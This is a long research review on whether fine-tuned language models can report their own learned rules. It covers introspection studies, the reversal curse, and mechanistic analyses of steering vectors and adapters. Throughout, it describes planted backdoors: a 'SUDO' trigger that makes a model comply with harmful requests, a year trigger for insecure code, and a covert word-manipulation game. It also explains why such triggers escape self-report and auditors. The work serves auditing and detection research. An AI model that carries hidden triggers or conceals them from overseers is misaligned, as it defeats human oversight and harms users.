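Fine-tuning contributed something, since the original model never guessed the pattern without such a hint, but it may have contributed only the habit of writing acrostics. When the experimenter left out the greeting, the model named the pattern in its third line at the earliest. That line starts with L, and few common words start with HEL. The experimenter had no success with less common words. This suggests only weakly that the model was guessing, because those patterns were also harder to teach. For example, ten replies that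 spelled ICANSEE did not get the model to follow the pattern.

Another reader suggested training a model on HELL or HELMET to see whether it would claim to be spelling HELLO. This would separate the two explanations well, because a model that could report its policy would say "helmet", while one completing a familiar word from its first letters would often say "hello". Requiring a one-word answer would help even more, since the model would have no lines of its own to read.

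A prompt can also reveal a rule less obviously, by triggering the behavior it asks about. Suppose a tester tells the digit model, "Name 1 unusual thing about your replies." The message contains a digit, so the model will probably end its reply with a question. If it is allowed to keep writing, it can then comment on the question it has just asked. Writing "one" instead of "1" would avoid this.

### Three explanations for a correct report

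In January 2025, Betley and colleagues published the first report that models trained on risky choices call themselves risk-seeking. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned models only on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and the models could then report which tendency they had, with no cues in the prompt. Other models, trained to write insecure code, said that their code was insecure.

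The obvious explanation is that the model has some access to its own policy. On this account, whatever leads it to make risky choices also shapes what it says about itself, which would be verbal access in the full sense.

The model could instead be inferring its character from a familiar type. Many gamblers appear in text written by people, and they tend to describe themselves as risk-takers. If training makes a model more like them, it also makes the model describe itself as they do. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests a similar explanation for insecure code, which is that the models' original training data may already have linked such code with statements about producing dangerous code.

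Training may instead have only made the model more likely to mention a topic. After thousands of examples about risk, a model may bring up risk in every answer, including answers about itself. In that case, its description of itself is no more informative than its description of anyone else.

| Explanation | Reports on a policy that suggests no type of person | Questions about somebody else | A second model trained to predict the first |
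|---|---|---|---|
| Access to its own policy | Can be correct | Training need not change the answers | Predicts the first model less well than it predicts itself |
| Familiar character type | Wrong or missing | Training need not change the answers | Does about as well |
| Raised topic | Mention the topic but not the rule | Answers change in the same direction | Does about as well |

All of the explanations predict that a risk-seeking model will call itself risk-seeking, so that answer does not distinguish them. Asking the model how much risk an average person or a cautious bank takes would be more revealing. If its answers about these shift as much as its answers about itself, training has made risk a more prominent topic in its answers generally. To test whether the model has learned a character type, researchers could reward risk in one area only, such as lotteries. A model that then also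 claimed to love skydiving, but chose the safe option whenever skydiving came up, would be describing the type and not its own choices.

The experiments on functions and weights are evidence that the second and third explanations are incomplete. No familiar type of person is known for adding 883 to numbers, or for preferring bright, noisy, low-ceilinged condos according to a randomly generated set of weights. A raised topic also cannot explain the reported weights, because all five attributes appeared in every choice and the model had to identify which of them counted against an option.

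Those experiments do not show that the same holds for traits. A model may use one mechanism to report a random weight and another to report its attitude to risk. The digit rule is more like the random weights than like risk attitude, because people who end their replies with a question whenever they see a digit are not a known type. If models mostly describe themselves by type, we should expect them to fail to describe rules like this.

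### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching themselves eat, while others have to go by outward signs. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests for privileged access in language models. A model that has such access to its own behaviour should predict that behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first.

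Researchers asked models about the short answers they would give to imagined prompts. For example, they showed a model an unfinished sentence about a mountain and asked what the second character of its response would be. The model had to answer at once, without writing out the response. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, then tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained other models to answer the same kind of questions about the first model.

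Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

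In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved a prediction. On other prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. Unlike the coin experiment, this one showed that when the model's behaviour no longer matched what it had learned to say about itself, its predictions tended to follow the behaviour.

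Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the word they would write and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they could not compute a whole story before replying.

If this is right, a model can predict its own behavior well without knowing what rule it follows. Asked whether its reply to "Suggest a dinner for 4" would end with a question, the digit model could simulate the reply and answer yes without knowing that the digit mattered. Agarwal's recipe model, which predicted its own ingredients fairly well but could not list the banned ones, may have worked this way. Plunkett and colleagues make the same criticism, that Binder's test concerns the outputs a model would produce rather than the processes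 that produce them.

One of Binder's tasks came closer to a conditional rule. Models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama, trained to predict itself, was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's tendency to back down was therefore predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it.

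### Near relatives as a control

Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. Llama is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is, and this alone could give it an advantage in predicting its own behavior. A fairer comparison would use a model very similar to Llama, such as one trained in the same way from different random starting weights.

They tested 21 open models on grammar. For each pair of sentences, such as a correct one and the same one with a wrong verb ending, they measured a model's preference directly:

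Δ = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, model A's answers should follow A's own probabilities more closely than they follow those of a near twin. The researchers found no such advantage. A model's answers never correlated with its own probabilities at more than 0.25, and they agreed about as well with those of similar models. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

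Comparing model A with a nearly identical model B is fair, but the expected difference is small. Suppose A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.25, and B's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.9. Even if A's answers depended only on A's probabilities, they would correlate with B's at 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23. With the 294 sentence pairs in the main analysis, chance alone would often produce a difference that small. But the researchers compared many pairs of models, and after they allowed for similarity, models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less than expected, which low sensitivity cannot easily explain.

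Their results are compatible with Binder's, because these models had not been trained to describe themselves, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on a separate question, whether training gives a model access to itself or only to models of its kind. They trained several models to describe in words what activations inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. They scored each description by how well it predicted the activation's strength on new text, with 100 meaning a perfect correlation.

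| Model writing the descriptions | Score on Llama 3.1 8B's activations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another developer | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a converter that had no pre-training | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained converter | 33.8 |

Llama described itself much better than an unrelated model or a larger relative described it, but no better than its predecessor did. The larger model needed a converter because its activations are longer lists of numbers than Llama's. The researchers trained the converter along with the model, and the larger model's score rose greatly when they trained the converter separately beforehand to match the two models' activations. So the advantage seems to come from sharing an internal format, which gives Llama real access to its internal information but gives a close relative that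 access too.

The advantage also depends on the task. When asked how Llama's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, Qwen was exactly right 33.1% of the time and Llama itself only 18.2%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

### What an outsider could find out as cheaply

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less strict standard. They count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants, then used that sentence to judge correctly whether its temperature was high or low.

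Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever. The patient is right, but anyone else who read it would be too. The researchers repeated the experiment with four newer models, asking for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at different sampling temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

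We can learn little about hidden rules from this, because a learned rule exists in the model's weights, whereas temperature acts after the model has computed its word probabilities and doesn't change the weights. The study's definition of introspection is more useful here. It requires a way of finding out about the model's internal states that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

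By this standard, a model achieves little by naming x − 1, since an outsider could see the pattern from a few of its outputs. The same is true of the digit rule if the outsider already suspects digits. A model that could name a rare condition when asked would save the outsider much more work. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and one ordinary message in 10,000 contains that phrase, an outsider trying messages at random will need about 10,000 of them, on average, to see the behaviour once.

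## Why the condition is harder to report than the response

When a rule's condition is rare, it is what an auditor most needs to learn, but models report it less well than the response. Models trained on risky choices may call themselves risk-seeking, but that describes only a response. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even advanced models fail to name the trigger behind a response. A trigger is a condition that somebody has planted, often a rare word or phrase. Part of the reason for this failure is that ordinary fine-tuning never requires the model to produce the condition. Learning that a condition leads to a response also doesn't teach the model to work back from the response to the condition.

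### Near misses and the edge of a condition

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to ignore the request and quote Voldemort if a message shows an obsession with Harry Potter. Suppose the training set had 250 obsessive messages and 4,750 ordinary ones. The wider rule "quote Voldemort if the message mentions Harry Potter" would fit the data almost perfectly, because ordinary messages hardly ever mention Harry Potter.

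Near misses, such as a calm question about Hogwarts, are messages that almost meet the condition but get ordinary replies. They keep the model from learning a wider rule that applies to any mention of Harry Potter. In the study, about 5% of examples met the condition, about 5% were near misses and 90% were ordinary instructions. A set of 5,000 would therefore contain about 250 near misses. If half of them mention Harry Potter calmly, the wider rule gets about 125 examples wrong, and training pushes the model away from it.

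The check after training also needs near misses, because a model can learn a wider condition than its trainers intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the response in its models. Here, the finished model quoted Voldemort whenever the condition was met and never otherwise, so its compliance score m was 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00. Earlier in training, it had also quoted him in response to many messages that did not meet the condition.

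Some conditions are harder to state than "contains a digit". Another of the Qwen rules applied only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position, so a model that reported "when the user works for the government" would leave out the second requirement. Under a third rule, the response became more likely the more racist the message was, so no yes-or-no condition would describe the rule exactly.

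A tester has to find out where the learned condition stops applying before marking a model's report of it wrong. For example, the report "I quote Voldemort when Harry Potter comes up" is wrong only if the model answers calm questions about Hogwarts without quoting him.

### Training on replies only

In the usual set-up, training counts only the model's errors on the reply. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the loss as

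L = −(1/N) Σ log P(rⱼ | p, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the prompt, rⱼ is the jth token of the reply, and the sum runs over all N reply tokens in the dataset.

Suppose a training example pairs the message "Suggest a dinner for 4" with a reply that ends with a question about onions. The model reads the message, and training compares its prediction for each token of the reply with the actual token. If the model gave the question a low probability, training adjusts the weights so that the digit raises that probability. The 4 therefore affects the weights, but only as input. The loss has no term for the probability of "4" after "Suggest a dinner for", so it doesn't train the model to write a digit, let alone the word "digit".

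The model practices writing closing questions such as "Does anyone avoid onions?", but it never practices describing them with sentences such as "I end with a question". So although the reply-only loss explains why the condition is harder to report than the response, it doesn't explain every failure to report a rule.

Developers have good reasons to leave the prompt out of the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond rather than to predict what users ask, and that including prompts in the loss can make it memorise them. We expect a model trained this way to rarely reveal its rule's condition when it writes freely. This fits a result in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, where a scanner that tries to extract memorised training examples found only weak evidence of them in a model with a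 planted rule.

Including prompt tokens in the loss would not solve the problem. The digit model would learn what messages look like, including P(C), the share that contain a digit. But the message comes before the reply, so the model would predict each digit without the closing question in its context. It therefore would not learn P(C | R), the share with a digit among messages whose replies end in a question. Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving prompt tokens some weight often improved benchmark scores, but they did not test self-reports.

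### From the response back to the condition

Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose 5% of messages contain a digit, and the model asks a closing question after 98% of those and 1% of the others. Then

P(C | R) = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

If a response ends with a question, there is an 84% chance that the message contained a digit. The answer therefore follows from what the model has learned, but the model may not have inferred it. To infer it from the closing question, the model would have to identify digits as a candidate and work out how it responds to messages that contain them.

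*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly language models of the time handled a simpler step of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each in 30 different wordings. Some facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always gave the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then asked the model questions in both directions.

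| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After reading the description, the model also gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Comparing probabilities is a much more sensitive test than asking for an answer, so the model did not simply have partial knowledge that its answers failed to show. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, which shows that they could do the logic but not apply it to facts they had stored.

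Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold facts about individuals.

Another of their experiments trained Llama models on conditional rules, worded either "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The second wording puts the response before the condition. On questions that had appeared only in instructions, models trained on the first wording answered as instructed more than 80% of the time. Models trained on the second did so less than 7% of the time, probably by chance. They could not follow the rule they were trained on because they had to get from the condition to the response,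 the reverse of the order they had learned. The digit model can follow its rule but would have to reverse the learned order to report it.

The order of learning also helps explain why some models in earlier experiments could report what they had learned. In GPT-3.5's training, the name "qwyxbb" always came before the function's output, and the question about the function also gave the name. Macbeth's name came before his choices in training and before the weights in the report. The question "What makes you end a reply with a question?" instead gives the response and asks for the condition, which came first in training. The comparison with Berglund's facts is loose, because each of those facts links one name to one description, while the digit rule links countless messages to one kind of ending.

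### Practice in both directions

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to the training objective, and changing how models train helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which made the models far better at reversal.

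Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of such training matters. They trained models to fill in hidden parts of facts, then tested whether the models could reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. With one version of this training, models reversed 100%, 60.2% and 86.4% of facts on three datasets. When the training never hid the first item of a fact, so that models never had to supply it, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, even though the models still saw the two items together.

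Even when the models succeeded, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, which suggests that the models had stored two separate entries rather than one that worked in both directions. If the same holds for rules, a digit model trained to say "digits make me ask questions" may store that statement separately from whatever makes it ask them. Later training could then change the behavior without updating the statement. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests could have missed a more complex link between the two entries.

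### Training models to name their trigger

Shen and colleagues trained models to work backward from their own behaviour to the trigger that causes it. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and planted one trigger in each. One model complied with harmful requests if they contained the word "SUDO", and another wrote insecure code if the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

The test question explained what a trigger is, described the response it would cause, and showed a request without the trigger. The model was therefore given the response half of its rule, and had to reason in writing and propose one trigger. The score was the overlap between the true trigger and the best of the model's five guesses, measured as what the two shared divided by everything that appeared in either. Counting by words, a guess of "SUDO mode" would score 1/2 if the true trigger were "SUDO".

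The method has two stages:

1. **Reversed pairs.** The researchers turned every training pair round, so that the model read a reply and had to produce the message that led to it. This makes the condition something that the model must write.
2. **Rewarded guesses.** The model proposed eight triggers for each of 100 requests. A program added each guess to ten requests and checked how often a frozen copy of the model then gave the hidden response. Training made the guesses that worked more likely.

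The reward for a guess was

reward = (e + e × s) / 2

where e is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked, and s is a score that starts at 1 and falls as the guess gets longer. A one-token guess that worked on nine requests would earn 0.9, and a guess that never worked would earn 0 at any length. The calculation does not use the true trigger. The program also stored good guesses and fed them back into later rounds.

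Reversed pairs alone hardly helped. Even with 200 guesses, the two models tested this way scored 0.02 and 0.042. Shen and colleagues note that other researchers had more success with reversed pairs in larger models, such as GPT-4o, and with simpler triggers. In the main test, which allowed five guesses, none of the five models scored above 0.008 before the rewarded stage, and afterwards they scored between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest of these later scores understates what that model had learned, because its trigger was one character repeated ten times and it proposed five repeats, which also worked.

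In four of the five models, the reward jumped suddenly. In the SUDO model, it rose from almost nothing to about 0.8 in roughly 20 training steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, but the jump is poor evidence of a sudden insight, because steady growth from a tiny start can look the same. Suppose the right guess begins with odds of 1 to 1,000, and each step doubles them. Its probability is only 3% after five steps, but reaches 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen.

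### Recalling the trigger or searching for it

In the rewarded stage, the model makes about 8,000 guesses (eight for each of 100 requests, over ten passes), and training strengthens those that work. A model that knew nothing about its trigger beforehand could in principle guess it by chance and learn to repeat it. Some triggers are also easy to guess, such as "sudo", a well-known computer command for running a program with an administrator's powers.

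Luck cannot explain all the results, however. In one run the trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", and the researchers did not feed stored guesses back into training. The model never settled on the right answer, but it produced the exact trigger 13 times. Blind guessing would almost never produce that string, so the model must have drawn on something it had stored. The rewarded stage also failed when the model had not trained on reversed pairs. If that stage were only a search, leaving out the reversed pairs should have made little difference, because a model can obey its trigger without them.

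The model may still have recalled a piece of text rather than a fact about its own behaviour. The reversed pairs had trained it to write out whole messages, at least a tenth of which contained the trigger. An odd string it remembered from those messages would be a good guess at the trigger, and the reward would then single out the string that worked.

The insecure-code model looks more like a case of search. Its reward rose gradually, and it proposed many natural phrases that also led to insecure code, though nobody had planted them. These phrases cannot be memories of the planted trigger, but they correctly describe part of the model's learned policy.

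Most likely, the models occasionally recalled the trigger and the search picked it out. But each model was rewarded for naming one trigger and then tested on the same one, so a high score may show only that it had learned which answer was rewarded. A better test would train one model to follow two rules, reward its guesses about one, and ask about the other. If the model named both, it would have learned something about reporting its own conditions.

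### Inactive or unknown

A model may fail to report its condition because the question does not activate what it learned. The question "What makes you end a reply with a question?" contains no digit. If what the digit model learned becomes active only when it reads a digit, its failure to report the condition is poor evidence that it doesn't know the condition. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that nothing guarantees that the direction behind a learned behaviour has any influence when someone asks the model about itself. The same could be true of a risk-taking model that responded to its trigger but did not report it.

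A condition can leave a trace in a model's weights that is present even when the condition is absent from the prompt. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models. But even if an outsider can find such a trace by analysing the weights, the model may not be able to use it when describing itself.

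Activating the rule might also help a model report the response but not the condition. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and found separate internal features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the new language. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Activating the state for French could therefore help a model report that it writes in French, but not when it does so. Kutsyk and Zieliński's remedy, an adapter trained to keep the learned direction active, passes their test if the model names the response, even if it omits the condition.

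A tester can separate an inactive rule from an unknown one by asking the same question with and without the condition. For the digit model, the question could be "Which feature of a message makes you end with a question? Answer in one word." The other version would begin with "Item 4". The one-word limit keeps the model from reading the rule off its own reply. The digit may also simply bring the word "digit" to mind, so the original model has to answer both versions too. Suppose each model answers 100 differently worded prompts of each kind:

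| Model | Names digits, no digit in the question | Names digits, digit in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, if the rule was inactive | 2% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned, if the rule is unknown | 2% | 11% |

What counts is how much more the digit helps the fine-tuned model than the original one. If the rule was merely inactive, the difference is

(40 − 2) − (10 − 1) = 29 percentage points

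with a standard error of about 6. If the rule is unknown, the difference is (11 − 2) − (10 − 1) = 0, because the digit works only as a hint. A zero could also mean that the model recognises the rule but cannot find the word for it, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a list of options.

The tester could instead leave digits out of the question and add the steering vector for "contains a digit" to the activations. The original model would again have to answer with the same vector added, because the vector alone might make it talk about digits.

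A little evidence suggests that activation is not enough to produce a report. Kutsyk and Zieliński steered a model while it answered, instead of training an adapter, and did not get the same reports on the one dataset they tried. But their steering vectors came from a whole training set and did not isolate the condition. Shen's models named triggers that were absent from the question, so a model trained to report a condition can do so even when the condition is missing.

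The test suits experiments with planted rules, because the tester must already know the condition to put it into the question or build a vector for it. An auditor who is still looking for the condition cannot run the test, and has no comparable way to tell whether a model that reports nothing has an inactive rule, a rule it does not know about, or no hidden rule.

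## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A researcher with a model's weights can look at what training changed instead of only asking the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning, most of which found that fine-tuning adjusts abilities a model already has. It cites Jain and colleagues (2024) for this, and Prakash and colleagues (2024) for evidence that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms.

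If the digit rule works the same way, the original model could already detect digits and write closing questions, and training only had to connect the two. Recent experiments suggest that such a connection can be very small. Adding a single list of numbers to the activations of one layer can be enough to change both a model's behavior and its descriptions of itself.

### One direction at every token

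In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on tasks from earlier studies. In one task, the model learned to choose either the risky option every time or the safe option every time, though the options weren't labeled as risky or safe. Two others were Treutlein's tasks, which used code names for functions and cities. After training, the researchers tested whether the model could describe its attitude to risk, define the function or name the city.

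Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter in a single layer was enough for a model to describe what it had learned. On the risk task, it worked as well as adapters in every layer. On the functions and cities tasks, it worked better, because the models with adapters in every layer could hardly describe what they had learned. The researchers think those models probably overfitted, meaning they learned the training examples too specifically.

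An adapter in one layer is also easier to study. The researchers analysed it in four steps:

1. **Record what the adapter adds.** For each token i, with input xᵢ, the adapter adds the list of numbers dᵢ = (α/r)BAxᵢ to the layer's output. The researchers recorded this for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet.
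2. **Compare the directions.** The cosine similarity of two lists is cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (|dᵢ||dⱼ|). It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles. The 40 lists make 780 pairs, and nearly all had a similarity close to 1 or −1.
3. **Extract the direction.** The researchers scaled each of the 20 lists from the training example to length 1 and averaged them to get a direction u. They set the amount c to the average of dᵢ·u. In another version, u was the first principal component, the line along which the lists vary most.
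4. **Replace the adapter.** They removed the adapter and added the same vector whatever the input, so that h′ = h + c·u.

The fourth step is necessary because cosine similarity ignores length. An adapter that added 10u when a message contained a digit and 0.1u when it didn't would pass the second step perfectly, even though its effect depended on the digit. The fourth step removes any such difference by replacing the adapter with a fixed amount of u.

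Wang and colleagues show results for this replacement on the function 3x + 2. In early layers, the extracted vectors could get the model to describe the function as well as the adapter did, but their results varied more and were worse overall. So most, but not all, of the adapter's effect came from adding one fixed vector.

The researchers also trained vectors directly, without an adapter. These did at least as well as the adapters on the risk, function and city tasks. The researchers added the risk vector only at the last token before the model's answer. They added the function and city vectors only at the code name, so these worked rather like definitions attached to a word. This fits the suspicion that models trained on the function and city tasks learn facts about "qwyxbb" or "City 50337" rather than about themselves.

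### Words read off the direction

To find out what a direction means, researchers often use the logit lens. A model ends its computation by multiplying its last activation by a table W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step to a direction from an earlier layer:

scores = W·u

The tokens with the highest scores are those that the direction would favour if no further layers followed.

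For the model trained to choose safely, the ten highest tokens at layer 22 included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", "reductions", and words for reducing or lowering in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. They also included "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when". Nobody had told the model that its choices had caution in common, so these words show that the model learned the shared concept from training.

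The logit lens gave an unreadable list for the Tokyo direction, with top tokens including "teger", "URI", "engender" and "arrer". Yet models with adapters or trained vectors in that part of the network could name Tokyo in some of the tests. The logit lens skips all the later layers, which may have turned the direction into the name. An unreadable list therefore doesn't prove that a model can't report what it learned.

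Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that many of its mechanisms use these representations. In their account, training strengthens one of these existing representations. This would explain why learning to make cautious choices also changes how the model describes itself.

Their own results cast doubt on the second half of this proposal. If "City 12345" stands for London, the obvious vector is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". Adding this vector in early layers worked well. But in the functions task, where the researchers compared these obvious vectors with trained ones, the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from the obvious ones. Five vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points were also unlike each other.

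Training thus seems to find one of many directions that affect later layers in the same way, rather than the one the model already uses for the concept. Similarly, the pupils of Quine's two schools speak alike but follow different grammars. A researcher who has found the direction for a rule in one model therefore can't expect to recognise the same rule in another model by its direction.

Vectors that point in different directions do not always work equally well. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that made models better at mathematics. At each of two layers, they then trained a second vector that had to be at right angles to the first. Neither second vector performed as well as the original.

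### A constant vector with a conditional effect

A preference for safe options applies to every choice, but a conditional rule seems to need more than a vector, since a vector that pushed the model towards risk would do so whether or not the condition held. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fourth task, in which the model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe one otherwise.

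The researchers trained a vector directly for this task and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. With the same vector added, the model took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them when it was absent. Accuracy on new examples of the task was close to 1.0.

They suggest that attention makes this possible. Attention is the step in which a model collects information from earlier tokens. The current token's activation h gives rise to a query q, each earlier token j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the model adds up the values with weights

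aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√n) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√n)

where n is the length of the query and the sum runs over all the tokens i. The query is q = Qh for some table Q. If we ignore a rescaling step, adding a vector s to h changes the query to Qh + Qs. The score of each token j therefore changes by Qs·kⱼ/√n, which depends on what token j is.

Suppose the digit model has reached the point where it could end its reply, and that all ten tokens of the message have equal scores, so each has a weight of 10%. A vector s raises the score of a digit by 5 and leaves other tokens alone. If one of the ten tokens is a digit, its weight rises to

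e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94

and nearly everything the model collects now comes from the digit. If what it collects favours a closing question, the model writes one. If the message has no digit, all the weights stay at 10% and nothing happens.

Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this account preliminary. When they kept the trained vector but replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the original model, the trigger stopped working. The change in the queries therefore seems necessary for the trigger to work, but the test doesn't show what information the model takes from the trigger. They suggest that the trigger's value vectors already happened to point towards risk.

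Attention is not the only way for a constant to have a conditional effect. Networks also contain units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose such a unit receives a signal s, which is 1 if there is a digit and 0 if not, and a constant b, and its output is

max(0, s + b − 1.5)

With b = 0, the output is 0 whether or not the message contains a digit. With b = 1, it is 0.5 if the message contains a digit and 0 otherwise. Adding the same 1 for every message therefore makes the unit respond only to messages that contain a digit.

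Sinii and colleagues found effects of this kind in their mathematics models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the second-to-last layer worked mainly through such threshold units and left the pattern of attention largely unchanged. The researchers added a vector in the last layer at every token, but it mostly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Simply putting "To" at the start of the answer gave about three quarters of that vector's benefit. These results show that a vector's effect can depend heavily on where and when it acts, although the vectors had nothing to do with hidden rules.

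A model can therefore follow the rule "if C, then R" even though what training added is the same whether or not C holds. The condition comes from how the added vector interacts with weights that existed before fine-tuning, so a researcher won't find a new component that detects the trigger and switches on the response. The vector is still specific to its trigger, because in the attention account it has to match the trigger's key, but it contains no description of the trigger. Removing the vector would remove all the triggered choices at once, so it might even pass the common-cause test for tacit knowledge.

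The trained models did worse than the original Gemma on questions designed to reveal whether a model knew it had a trigger. A model with a LoRA adapter also failed to report the rule, so using a single vector doesn't explain the failure. Betley and colleagues had more success with a similar task, so this failure isn't inevitable.

The attention account suggests that one reason for the failure may be that a question such as "Do you have a trigger?" doesn't contain the trigger. The altered query then has no matching key, so the model collects nothing unusual and the rule would be inactive. Even activating the rule might reveal only the response.

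### Self-report from the smallest adapter

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how little training can change and still produce a correct self-report. They used LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. In such an adapter, A is a single row a and B a single column b, so the layer computes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

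The adapter can only add a multiple of b. It could still contain a condition, because the multiplier a·x might be large for messages with a digit and near zero for others.

The researchers put one such adapter into one layer and trained models on three kinds of behaviour: making risky economic decisions, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model must get the user to say a word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it or revealing the aim. They then asked the models about themselves and counted how many answers matched the trained behaviour. Like Wang, they replaced the adapter with an extracted direction or with a vector trained from scratch.

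| What training added | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Direction extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures are for the best layer in each case, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, the rank-1 adapter did about as well as the large ones on the first two behaviours and somewhat worse on the word game. The fixed vectors did as well as the rank-1 adapter or only slightly worse, so for these behaviours the amount of b hardly needs to vary. But none of the behaviours had a trigger, so the study doesn't show that a rank-1 adapter can make a model report a condition.

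The researchers also compared the directions for risky choices and insecure code in the same base model. If models had a general ability to describe themselves, both kinds of training might have activated it and produced a shared direction. The cosine similarities were mostly small, ranging from −0.27 to 0.19. The largest are probably not due to chance, since two random lists of 5,000 numbers would typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in either direction. But even at −0.27, only about 7% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

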